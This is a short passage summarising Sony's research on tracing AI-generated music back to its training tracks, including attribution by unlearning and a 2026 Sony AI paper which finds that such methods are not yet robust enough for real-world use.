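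Sony is developing an attribution system that connects directly to the model if the developer cooperates and otherwise works from the generated music alone, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Group develops tech to track original music in AI-generated songs (report)*. Sony's researchers have also tested attribution by unlearning, in which they make a model forget a generated track and see which training tracks are affected. Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Group’s blueprint for AI music detection tech is promising* reports that this method pointed to a small number of training tracks, while similarity-based methods gave a more diffuse result. When the researchers tested it on tracks known to be in the training data, it identified them perfectly. That is encouraging, but finding a copy of a known track is easier than dividing credit for a new song among thousands of influences.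 *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew* (Serrà, Goswami and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Sony AI, says that attribution methods are not yet reliable or robust enough for real-world use.
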